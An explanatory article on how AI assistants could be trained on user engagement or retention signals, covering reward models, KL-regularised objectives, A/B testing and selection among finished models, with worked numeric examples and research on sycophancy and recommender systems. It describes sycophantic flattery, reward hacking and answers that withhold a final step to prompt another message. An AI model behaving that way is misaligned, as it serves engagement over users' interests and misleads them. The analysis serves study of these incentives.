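# Training AI assistants on user engagement and retention, and whether outsiders could detect it

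## How an assistant is trained after pretraining, and what its users' behaviour records

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text, one small piece at a time. Companies build them in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Post-training is everything after that, and is meant to turn the text predictor into a useful assistant that answers a question instead of continuing it with similar questions, and that declines some requests.

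Post-training needs some measure of which answers are better. A company can pay people to grade answers, count how often users click a thumbs-up, or record what users do next, such as whether they send another message, stay for an hour or come back the next day. Training on what users do next is training on engagement, or on retention if the measure is whether they return. The effects of such training on an assistant, and whether anyone outside the company could detect it, depend on how post-training works.

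### From text predictor to assistant

OpenAI outlined its training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), after it had withdrawn a ChatGPT update for being sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI says it takes a pretrained model, fine-tunes it on example answers, and then runs reinforcement learning on it.

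Supervised fine-tuning works much like pretraining, but the model learns to predict answers to prompts instead of web pages. The company collects prompts paired with answers it would be happy to see, some written by people and others by existing models. This teaches the model to respond like an assistant, but the model can only imitate the examples, and good examples are expensive. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is often easier to get people to say which of two answers is better than to get an expert to write a good one.

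The next step is to collect judgements of the model's answers. In the standard method that Rafailov and colleagues review, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Commercial grading can be more elaborate. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article based on leaked documents, describes hundreds of contractors who grade ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. A contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. The scores run from 1 to 7, according to *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, a summary of the same material in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. Under the instructions, graders favour accurate help that fits the user's intent, in a clear and suitably warm style, and mark down flattery. However, *ChatGPT transcripts are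 reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that they flag only obvious factual mistakes. This suggests that OpenAI checks accuracy elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning consumes far more scores than people can supply by hand. In this kind of training the model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and the training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. The score is the reward. To produce rewards in bulk, the company trains a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a person would have given to an answer no person has seen. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned assistant with one extra layer, which puts out a single number. When the data are choices between two answers, the usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) ties the numbers to the choices like this:

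$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers and $r$ is the reward. When the two rewards are equal, the formula predicts that people will pick each answer 50% of the time. When they differ by 1, it predicts that people will pick the answer with the higher reward about 73% of the time, and when they differ by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

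Models can also be trained to predict what users will do, rather than which answer people prefer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Besides an ordinary preference model, Meta trained a set of smaller models, each of which reads a conversation and a candidate answer and estimates the probability of one user action, such as writing again within ten minutes. The two kinds of model are technically similar, but the preference model learned from annotators' choices and the smaller models learned from server logs.

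OpenAI says that in the next stage, reinforcement learning, it gives the model a prompt, rates the answers, and updates the model to make higher-rated answers more likely. The rating combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. It did not publish the weights, its list of signals ends in "and so on", and it says it is always trying new ones.

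In the simplest case, such a mix is a weighted sum. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) gives a full example from Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. After each of the chatbot's turns, a model makes 39 predictions, each about one user behaviour over one span of time, so a behaviour such as returning to the app accounts for several of them. The reward is the weighted sum of these predictions, with positive weights for behaviours the developers want more of and negative weights for those they want less of. The team can change the aim by trying new weights, without retraining the model that makes the predictions.

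### Why training stays near a reference model

A developer who pushed the reward as high as possible would get a bad assistant. The reward model has learned from a limited range of answers and is reliable only on similar ones. Far enough outside that range, it will score some strange answers highly, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding them. People in the field call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it was supposed to measure does not.

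Meta encountered a version of this. Before releasing a new model, Nie and colleagues measure how often the reward model scores the new model's answers higher than the previous version's. For successful releases, the figure on real users' prompts was usually between 50% and 65%. For the twelfth version, it rose to 70.7%, while on internal testers' prompts it fell to 43.7%. With real users, that version lowered one engagement measure by 2.9% and left the other flat. The team concluded that it had overfitted the reward model, and afterwards treated anything above 65% as a warning.

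The common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it stood before this round of reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons: the penalty keeps answers in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the assistant from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) adds that it preserves the model's command of language. Written out, the training looks for the model $\pi$ that achieves

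$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts $x$. The first term is the expected reward of the answers the model gives. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. To compute it, take the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for each answer and average over the answers the new model gives. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

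This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer starts with the probability it had under the reference model, gets multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and then $Z(x)$ rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to one. (Some papers put $\beta$ on the other side. In Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, it multiplies the reward, so a larger value means more pressure instead of less.)

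Suppose the reference model answers some question plainly 80% of the time, and the other 20% of the time gives the same answer but ends with a question to the user. The plain answer has reward 0 and the one ending in a question has reward 1. With $\beta = 1$, the share of answers that end in a question rises from 20% to about 40%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 65%, and with $\beta = 0.25$ to 93%, so a habit the model already had becomes its normal way of answering. An answer to which the reference model gave zero probability would stay at zero, whatever its reward.

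Real training only approximates this formula. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the common algorithms optimise stand-ins for the objective. Direct preference optimisation, a shortcut introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the assistant directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Best-of-N selection, another shortcut, draws N answers from the unchanged assistant and serves the one with the highest reward.

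None of these methods depends on where the reward came from. The *Unifying* paper gives two cases, human preferences and automatic checks of correctness, in which the objective is the same and only the source of $r$ differs. Predicted return visits are another source, since Zhu and colleagues used a reward that included them in both direct preference optimisation and conventional reinforcement learning. In the toy example, the resulting assistant would be identical whether the closing question earned its 1 because graders thought it helpful or because users who saw it tended to write back.

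### What a chat product records

A company that runs a chat product has plenty of candidates for $r$. They fall into three kinds:

- Answer-quality signals score the answer itself. Graders' ratings belong here, along with automatic checks (whether a program passes its tests, say) and verdicts on whether an answer follows written rules.
- Approval signals record a user's stated liking: a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, an emoji reaction, a choice between two answers shown side by side.
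- Engagement signals measure what users do after an answer. They send another message, have the answer regenerated, copy part of it, end the session after two minutes or two hours, and return or fail to return the next day or within seven days. Retention is the share of users who come back within a set time such as those seven days.

Some signals don't fit neatly into one category on the list. A paid grader's score counts as answer quality only if the grader was told to judge quality, and at Meta the annotators ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were. Zhu and colleagues track users' appreciation and agreement, which look like approval, but a classifier inferred them from what users wrote next, not from anything they clicked. Regenerating an answer adds activity to the log even when the user did so because the first answer was useless.

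*UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of how users experience AI assistants, drew a random sample of 400,000 dialogue turns and found that explicit feedback was extremely sparse compared with records of what users did. Users have little reason to leave feedback because it does almost nothing to help them finish their task. Behavioural data is plentiful but hard to interpret, and two systems can score the same behaviour in opposite ways. *UXBench* treats a very fast follow-up to a long answer as a sign that the user skimmed it, and counts that against the answer. Meta's continuation signal counts any message within ten minutes in the answer's favour. A message sent five seconds after a long answer could therefore count against the answer in *UXBench* and in its favour under Meta's signal.

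*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) tries to choose deliberately among these signals. It considers several, including thumbs ratings, continued conversation, the tone of the user's next message and whether the user returns the following day. It chooses the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer, on the grounds that hearts are common enough at scale, easy to interpret, and correlated with longer-term measures such as retention. Even a team that chooses an approval signal may therefore do so partly because it tracks engagement.

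Return visits are attractive partly because the server logs them automatically, so collecting them takes no extra work. Zhu and colleagues would have liked to use changes in patients' depression scores, but the questionnaire is a burden to fill in, and the people who do so are not typical.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return suggests the product was useful, and that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) presents aggregate figures on how often people use ChatGPT and for what. Neither document is evidence that OpenAI uses return visits as a reward in training. Businesses ordinarily count returning customers, and a company can track that number for years without using it to train a model.

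### A/B tests

Most of what companies know about engagement comes from A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares what they do. If users chose for themselves, the new version would attract the curious and the heavy users, and a difference in behaviour might reflect who they were. With random assignment and large enough groups, the version is the only systematic difference between the groups.

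Meta's procedure is typical. Nie and colleagues usually give the new model to 10% of traffic and the current model to another 10%, then compare the two groups over one week. They report breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of periods in that week (days, for instance) in which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average total engagement among people who used the product at all. They give each result as a percentage lift over the control group. If the control group were active on 2.0 days out of seven and the test group on 2.2, breadth would be up 10%. Their fourteenth version raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. A version that draws in many casual visitors may raise breadth but lower depth, because those visitors bring down the average among active users.

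OpenAI runs small A/B tests before it releases a ChatGPT update, and it says it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". An A/B test measures how people respond to an existing version without changing the model, and the company decides what to do with the result.

The company keeps the logs, test results, reward models and the weights in the sum internal. A user, journalist or regulator with an ordinary account can only type prompts and read answers. Could anyone outside the company tell if it put engagement signals into the reward?

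## How a reward for engagement differs from a reward for good answers

A reward for engagement and a reward for quality often favour the same answers, because people come back to an assistant that helped them. They favour different answers when an unhelpful answer would bring the user back, or when a helpful one would not. If the two rewards always favoured the same answers, nobody outside a company could tell which one it had used, and few people would have reason to mind.

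### Three definitions

Let $x$ be a prompt, including the conversation so far, and $y$ an answer to it.

A quality reward $r_Q(x,y)$ is the score that an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns under a fixed standard, such as the share of tests a program passes or the grade a trained grader would give. It depends only on $x$ and $y$, so a company can compute it before any user sees the answer.

An approval reward is the verdict that a user can be expected to give:

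$$r_A(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[V\mid x,y\big]$$

Here $V$ could be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Two equally good answers can get different ratings if users like one more.

An engagement reward is a measure of what the user can be expected to do afterwards:

$$r_E(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-1}e_k\;\Big|\;x,y\Big]$$

For a reward based on return visits, $e_k$ is 1 if the user comes back on the $k$-th day after the answer and 0 if they don't. The discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) sets how much later days count. At $\gamma=0$, only the first day counts. A company that cares about the next message can use the same formula with conversation turns in place of days.

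Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has rewarded its video-ranking system for bringing users back sooner. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system is trained to minimize the time between a user's last request in one session and their first request in the next. It minimizes a discounted sum of these gaps, with a discount factor of 0.95, so the fifteenth gap counts about half as much as the first. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) suggests one divided by the gap as the reward, so a return after half a day gets eight times the reward of a return after four days.

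The expectation in $r_E$ covers the assistant's later answers as well as the user's behaviour, because whether a user comes back next week depends partly on what the assistant tells them in the meantime. The engagement reward for one answer can therefore change when the model changes, even if the prompt, the answer and the user stay the same.

### Object, delay, noise and the user

An engagement reward scores the user's behaviour, which depends on more than the answer. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) tested different rewards on a robot that talked to visitors in a public place. The robot could vary how fast it spoke and how much detail it gave, and a simple learning algorithm came to favour whichever style earned more reward. When the reward was the visitor's rating, the robot settled on a normal speed, with either concise or detailed replies. Fast, detailed replies had a success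 rate of 0% when the reward was for bringing the conversation to a close, but they were one of the two styles the algorithm preferred when the reward was for a conversation of at least two turns.

The rewards also arrive at different times. A grader can score an answer as soon as it is finished, and a thumbs-up usually comes soon after, but one-month retention can't be measured until a month has passed. At Kuaishou, the reward for a session usually arrived hours or days later. By then, the system being trained was different from the version that had earned the reward, and Cai and colleagues found that this made training unstable.

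The delay before a user returns makes it harder to tell which answer deserves the credit. If an answer raises the chance that a user returns tomorrow from 60% to 61%, a company would need nearly 40,000 users in each group of an A/B test to detect the difference reliably, whereas a grader who reads the two answers can often tell immediately which is better. Cai and colleagues attribute the noise in retention to events outside the app, differences between weekends and weekdays, and heavy users who return quickly whatever the app shows them. Their live system eventually raised next-day retention by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063% over the previous method. These are large gains for the business, where they say 0.01% is already statistically significant.

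Engineers usually deal with the noise by adding signals that arrive sooner. Cai and colleagues trained a system to maximise retention, but they added watch time and interactions such as likes and comments to the training, reasoning that these go together with faster returns, and gave them the same weight as return time. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that, for language models, feedback becomes sparse and noisy as the horizon grows, and training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. There is also no agreed way to find the weights that maximise long-term retention, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Experiments can test only a few combinations of weights, and ordinary logs mix up the effect of the content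 with differences between users.

Finally, a company can raise an engagement reward by changing the user. If the reward counts daily returns with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.95$, an answer that makes a return tomorrow 20 percentage points more likely, with no effect after that, adds 0.20. An answer that makes the user 1 percentage point more likely to return on every day from then on also adds 0.20, because $0.01/(1-0.95)=0.20$. The reward is the same whether this small, lasting habit comes from a new interest in chemistry or from a loss of confidence in writing an email alone.

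If a reward scores answers against a fixed standard of quality, changes in the user don't affect the score. A reward for user approval falls between this and a reward for engagement. An answer can get a higher rating by persuading the user that it is right, but a reward based on a single rating gives no credit for making the user easier to please next week.

### Two answers to one question

In an invented example, a user asks how to move their photos off an old phone. Answer A gives all the steps. Answer B gives all but the last and offers to continue. Graders score A at 0.9 and B at 0.7. After A, 30% of users send another message, compared with 55% after B, many of whom ask for the missing step. The reference model gives A 80% of the time, and $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, is 0.1.

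By the exact solution from the previous section, training on quality alone multiplies the odds of A over B by $\exp(0.2/0.1)$, or about 7.4. This raises the odds from 4:1 to about 30:1, so the assistant gives A about 97% of the time. Training only on the chance that the user sends another message multiplies the original odds by $\exp(-0.25/0.1)$, or about 0.08, and the share of A falls to about 25%.

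A company is more likely to mix the two. With weight $w$ on engagement and $1-w$ on quality, A's advantage in reward is

$$0.2\,(1-w)-0.25\,w \;=\; 0.2-0.45\,w$$

which is zero when $w=4/9$.

| Weight on engagement | Reward of A | Reward of B | Share of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 92% |
| 4/9 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 76% |
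| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 25% |

At a weight of 4/9, the assistant behaves as it did before training, so someone who compared it with the reference model would find no change. Yet it gives the complete answer 80% of the time, when it would have done so 97% of the time without the engagement signal. At a weight of 0.2, the comparison makes the company look even better, because the assistant gives the complete answer more often than before training. The harm from an engagement reward is the difference between the actual assistant and the one the company would have had without that reward, and that second assistant usually doesn't exist.

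The result also depends on which kind of engagement the company measures. Suppose 50% of users who got A come back within a week, compared with 45% of those who got B, because the missing step annoys some people. Training on weekly return alone would then raise the share of A from 80% to about 87%, whereas the other engagement reward would lower it.

### Cases that strain the definitions

A tutor's pupils may come back because they are learning. Quality and engagement are then both high, though approval may be lower if the exercises are hard. Training on return visits would favour this good teaching, but it would equally favour a tutor whose pupils come back because they can't do their homework without help. The visit logs could look the same for both tutors, but an exam that the pupils sit alone would tell them apart.

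Someone who asks how to stop a tap dripping, and succeeds, has no reason to write again that evening, so an assistant rewarded for getting another message gets no reward for solving the problem. If the reward is based on whether users return within a month, it depends on whether the person has other problems to bring. For someone who needs help with one letter a year, even a perfect letter will do almost nothing to increase that reward.

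A user might give every flattering answer a thumbs-up and still leave after three weeks. Approval and seven-day retention would both be high, but thirty-day retention would show the loss. An approval reward would therefore not reflect the problem, and an engagement reward would reflect it only if it measured a long enough period.

The hardest case is a user who returns every day and wishes they didn't, because rewards for engagement, approval and answer quality all leave out the wish to stop. The user's engagement is high over any time period. Their approval may also be high, since a person can like each answer and still regret the time spent. Graded quality may be high too, because a grader who reads the answers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

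### The case for return visits

Despite these problems, retention may measure quality better than ratings do. Users rate an answer by how it seems at the time. By the time they decide whether to come back, they may have tried the recipe, sent the email or found out that the advice was wrong. Recommender researchers often start from this idea. In *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, Liu and Xue (2024) treat a return as an overall estimate of the user's satisfaction at the end of the session, and spread the credit over the items the user saw. However, their method assumes that returning reflects satisfaction.

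Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, give a more careful version. They accept that people sometimes return on impulse, and propose that impulse and real usefulness leave different traces over time. In their model, the rate at which a user arrives at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t'<t}\Big(\alpha^{1}_{t'}\beta^{1}e^{-\beta^{1}(t-t')}+\alpha^{2}_{t'}\beta^{2}e^{-\beta^{2}(t-t')}\Big)$$

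The constant $\mu$ is a base rate, and the sum runs over past visits $t'$. Each visit gives the arrival rate two boosts, one from how tempting the content was (superscript 1) and one from how useful it was (superscript 2). The key assumption is $\beta^1>\beta^2$, which means that the boost from temptation fades faster. (These $\beta$s are rates of decay and have nothing to do with the price of drifting from a reference model.)

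Suppose the boost from temptation decays at a rate of 1 per day and the boost from usefulness at 0.05 per day. After a week, less than 0.1% of the temptation boost remains, compared with about 70% of the usefulness boost. A company could therefore separate the two by tracking visits for weeks, but not by checking only whether people returned the next day. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this separation is possible under mild conditions, and show on synthetic data that recommending by estimated usefulness serves the simulated users much better than recommending by engagement. The proof holds only for users who behave as the model assumes, and the model leaves out long-term addiction.

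Platforms have some evidence that low-quality content reduces engagement in the long run, even when it raises it at first. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. Removing the terms against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts mattered most. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was above that of a comparison group. Meta usually ran one-week A/B tests for its AI characters, which would have ended before either reversal.

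*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect such reversals. In its model, a user visits more often when the content is useful enough to outweigh a natural decline, and stops coming when it regularly isn't. Interest also falls with long use. A platform that wants long-run engagement therefore has a reason to suggest a break, even though this reduces activity today.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, when optimisation is weak, training makes an assistant agree with users' false beliefs more often if, among the reference model's own answers, those that agree earn a higher average reward than those that correct the user. This holds for any reward. If the reward is thumbs-up, training has this effect when people rate agreement more highly than correction. If the reward is thirty-day retention, it has this effect when people whose mistakes the assistant endorsed return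 more over the next month than people it corrected. Defenders of retention are relying on them returning less. The clickbait results make that plausible, but a reader learns within seconds that a headline was misleading, while someone with a flattering assistant may not learn that they were wrong for months, if ever.

### When people do more than they want to

Rewarding engagement assumes that what people do reveals what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) disputes this with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed the refill. The host means well and sees the same behaviour in both cases.

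In their model, a user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each useful item is worth $\bar v$ on average, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item there is a probability $q$ that the user still has a reason to go on. There is also a probability $p$ that the item is so moreish that the user carries on automatically, whether they have a reason to or not. They call the automatic response system 1 and the considered one system 2, and judge the user's welfare by system 2. The expected net benefit of a session, $S$, and its expected length in items, $T$, are

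$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term of each formula covers the part of the session the user wanted. The second covers the rest, when the user gets nothing from the items and wastes time. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

With $\bar v=3$, $W=1$, $q=0.5$ and no moreishness, the user consumes 2 items per session on average and gains 4. If the platform finds content that stays useful for longer, raising $q$ to 0.8, the average session grows to 5 items and the benefit to 10. If it instead makes the content more moreish, raising $p$ to 0.75, sessions grow to the same average length, but the benefit falls to 1. As $p$ increases further, average session length keeps rising until it reaches 6 items at $p=0.8$, where the benefit is zero. Just beyond that point, the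 user quits.

The problem can arise even when users don't act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximises engagement is worse for users than the best available, either it creates a stronger impulse to keep going or it holds people for longer while giving them less per item. They illustrate the second case with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Answer B in the photo example works the same way. The user who writes back for the last step is acting sensibly, but is still worse off for having to send another message.

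They also say that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available if no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same per item. So the argument against engagement rewards depends on the content. An assistant that people use to fix spreadsheets may produce little that is moreish.

In the model, retention is a better signal of user benefit than session length, because the considered side of the user decides whether to open the app at all and does so only when the user expects to gain something. The signal is still coarse. In the example above, raising $p$ from 0 to 0.79 cuts the benefit of a session from 4 to about 0.2, and the user still opens the app every time. Retention is more informative across a large population, because people with better things to do leave first. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the number of users alongside the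 length of their sessions, since longer sessions among fewer people are a warning sign.

That remedy works only if people open the app deliberately. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation to future work, and Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that some return visits are impulsive too. If someone opens the app without thinking whenever they are bored, counting visits has the same weakness as measuring session length.

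### Evidence from recommender systems

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether engagement and stated wishes diverge on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's ranking for each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

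Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking to recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political tweets. The ranking also showed them tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to their political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's internal experiments had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the site, so a ranking can increase engagement while choosing political tweets that people like less.

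This is good evidence against treating engagement as satisfaction, but weaker evidence against treating retention that way, because the study looked at one moment and didn't track who came back. It also sampled online workers, who were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Since a ranking gradually influences whom people follow, the "recent tweets" comparison already included some of the ranking's effects.

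Several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and Cunningham and colleagues say that those users spent much less time on the platform and returned less often. So ranking by engagement raises retention as well as time spent, and on Twitter it did so while showing people political content they liked less. These experiments don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the platforms' normal rankings also take quality into account.

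Other findings in the same review favour retention. Several platforms found that predicted answers to at least one of their survey questions about individual posts correlated with long-term retention, although they couldn't point to public evidence. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that saving items and engaging deeply with varied content predicted retention, while large amounts of shallow browsing were often a misleading signal. It also found that people whose sessions passed 20 minutes came back about 2.7 hours sooner than people with shorter sessions. Keen users may do both, so this doesn't show that longer sessions cause people to return sooner.

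None of this research shows whether higher retention makes people's lives better or worse. Changes to ranking typically move broad measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months.

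### What each side has to assume

A company that uses retention to measure answer quality has to assume that people mostly return by choice, and that any appeal an answer has beyond its usefulness fades before the measurement ends. It also needs users who have recurring problems and alternatives they could switch to. Someone whose assistant holds two years of their notes, for example, may keep using it after it has become worse than its rivals.

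Critics of engagement rewards have to assume that people keep returning for weeks or months to something they would rather use less. They must also assume that training can find the answers that cause this, which requires the reference model to produce such answers at least occasionally. They also have to judge which of a user's wishes count. Kleinberg and colleagues openly favor the reflective self over the impulsive one, but someone who thinks an evening of idle chat is as good as any other will see fewer mistakes in the same logs. Stated wishes have faults too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what participants said they wanted, the selection became less partisan, but almost entirely because it included fewer tweets from the other political side.

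It is unclear how far evidence from feeds applies to assistants. A feed shows the next item without any effort from the user, whereas a chatbot's user has to type something. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to cases where the user must choose what comes next. In those cases, choosing interrupts the user's automatic response, unless the previews trigger it again. An assistant that ends each answer with a tempting invitation to continue offers something like a preview. It also writes its own content, so it can adjust that content far more finely than a feed that selects from other people's posts. Anderson and colleagues worry most about people who ask an assistant for help with relationships and hard decisions, where a retention target rewards more conversation even when less would be better for them.

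Surveys could help show whether people use a particular product a lot because it is useful or because it is moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much they wanted to use it and comparing their answers with how much they did. In their model, two users each view five items, but the one with the useful session wanted all five and the one with the moreish session wanted two.

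## How engagement data can enter training, and what companies are known to have done

A company that records return visits can use them at several points in building an assistant, only some of which involve a reward. "Training on engagement" can therefore mean different things, and a company can truthfully deny one while doing another.

### Five routes

The most direct way to train on engagement is to use engagement itself as the reward, much as Kuaishou did with its video rankings. This is slow for a chatbot because developers have to wait during each round of training to see whether users return, and those users have to talk to half-trained versions in the meantime.

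A company can avoid the wait by training a reward model on its logs to predict whether a user will return, as Slingshot AI did for its chatbot Ash. This is also training on engagement, because the assistant learns, through the reward model, to produce responses that are associated with users returning in the logs.

Training on thumbs-up clicks, or on users' choices between two answers, is strictly training on approval rather than engagement, because the reward doesn't include anything users do afterwards. It may still raise engagement if users both upvote warm answers and come back more often to a warm assistant. And if the company chose that approval signal because it raised daily use, engagement data helped determine the reward without being part of it.

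A company can also use engagement data to choose among finished models, without changing the training reward. It builds several candidates, gives each to a random group of users, and releases the one whose users return most. The training code would not mention engagement, because no model is rewarded for it. This is still optimisation for engagement, since users' behaviour determines which model is released, though many engineers wouldn't call it training. If each winner becomes the starting point for the next set of candidates, the effect can build up over successive rounds, as in selective breeding.

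Finally, a new model can inherit habits from an older one. OpenAI says that the example answers it uses for fine-tuning come from people or from existing models. Suppose an older model learned from engagement data to end 60% of its answers with an offer to do more. A new model trained to imitate those answers will do the same about 60% of the time, unless someone edits the offers out. The new model's developer may have no user data, and may be a different company from the one that trained the older model. The habit still comes from engagement training, although it would be misleading to say that the new model's developer trained on engagement.

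All five routes affect the weights of the model that people use, the numbers that determine what text it produces in response to other text. Notifications, price cuts and streak counters also bring people back, but they don't change the model. The break reminders that OpenAI added to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025 don't change it either, because they are pop-up messages from the app.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation. Editing it can change every answer without changing the model's weights. In April 2025, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt to make the model less flattering, before replacing the model itself.

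### Why choosing among finished models is cheap

Suppose that 40% of users return within a week, and that a new version of the assistant would raise this to 40.5%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of users that an A/B test needs in each group to detect the difference:

$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^{2}}=\frac{16\times 0.24}{0.005^{2}}\approx 154{,}000$$

Here $p$ is the share of users who return, $p(1-p)$ is the variance of that yes-or-no outcome, and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The factor of 16 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

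Return visits are therefore far too coarse to score single answers. Each user's return is recorded as 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.49, nearly a hundred times the half-percentage-point effect. Training can still use such data by pooling it. A reward model fitted to ten million conversations might learn that answers with some feature go with slightly more returns, a pattern too small to detect in any single conversation. But the company then has to build the reward model, stop the assistant from exploiting its errors, and separate the effect of an answer from the effect of the kind of user who tends to get it.

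A company can avoid this work by choosing among finished models. It tests each candidate on a large random group of users and compares the averages. It probably runs such tests already. Suppose there are ten candidates, and their true return rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The best of ten is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate would have a return rate of nearly 40.8%.

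The company can't see the true rates, but with 154,000 users per candidate, its measurements would typically be off by only about 0.13 points. Picking the candidate with the highest measured rate would then gain about 0.75 points over picking one at random. The whole test needs around 1.5 million users, which would be 0.3% of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported for ChatGPT in spring 2025.

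A much smaller test would gain the company nearly as much. With a tenth as many users per candidate, the typical error rises to 0.4 points, so the company could no longer reliably detect a half-point difference, but picking the apparent winner would still gain about 0.6 points on average. The company needs the large test if it wants to know which model is better, but if it only wants to do better than chance, it can save most of the expense.

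Choosing the candidate with the highest return rate also selects for any trait that tends to go with a high return rate, even if nobody rewards that trait or notices it. For example, if flattery and return rate have a correlation of 0.5 across the candidates, the chosen candidate will on average be about 0.77 standard deviations more flattering than a typical one.

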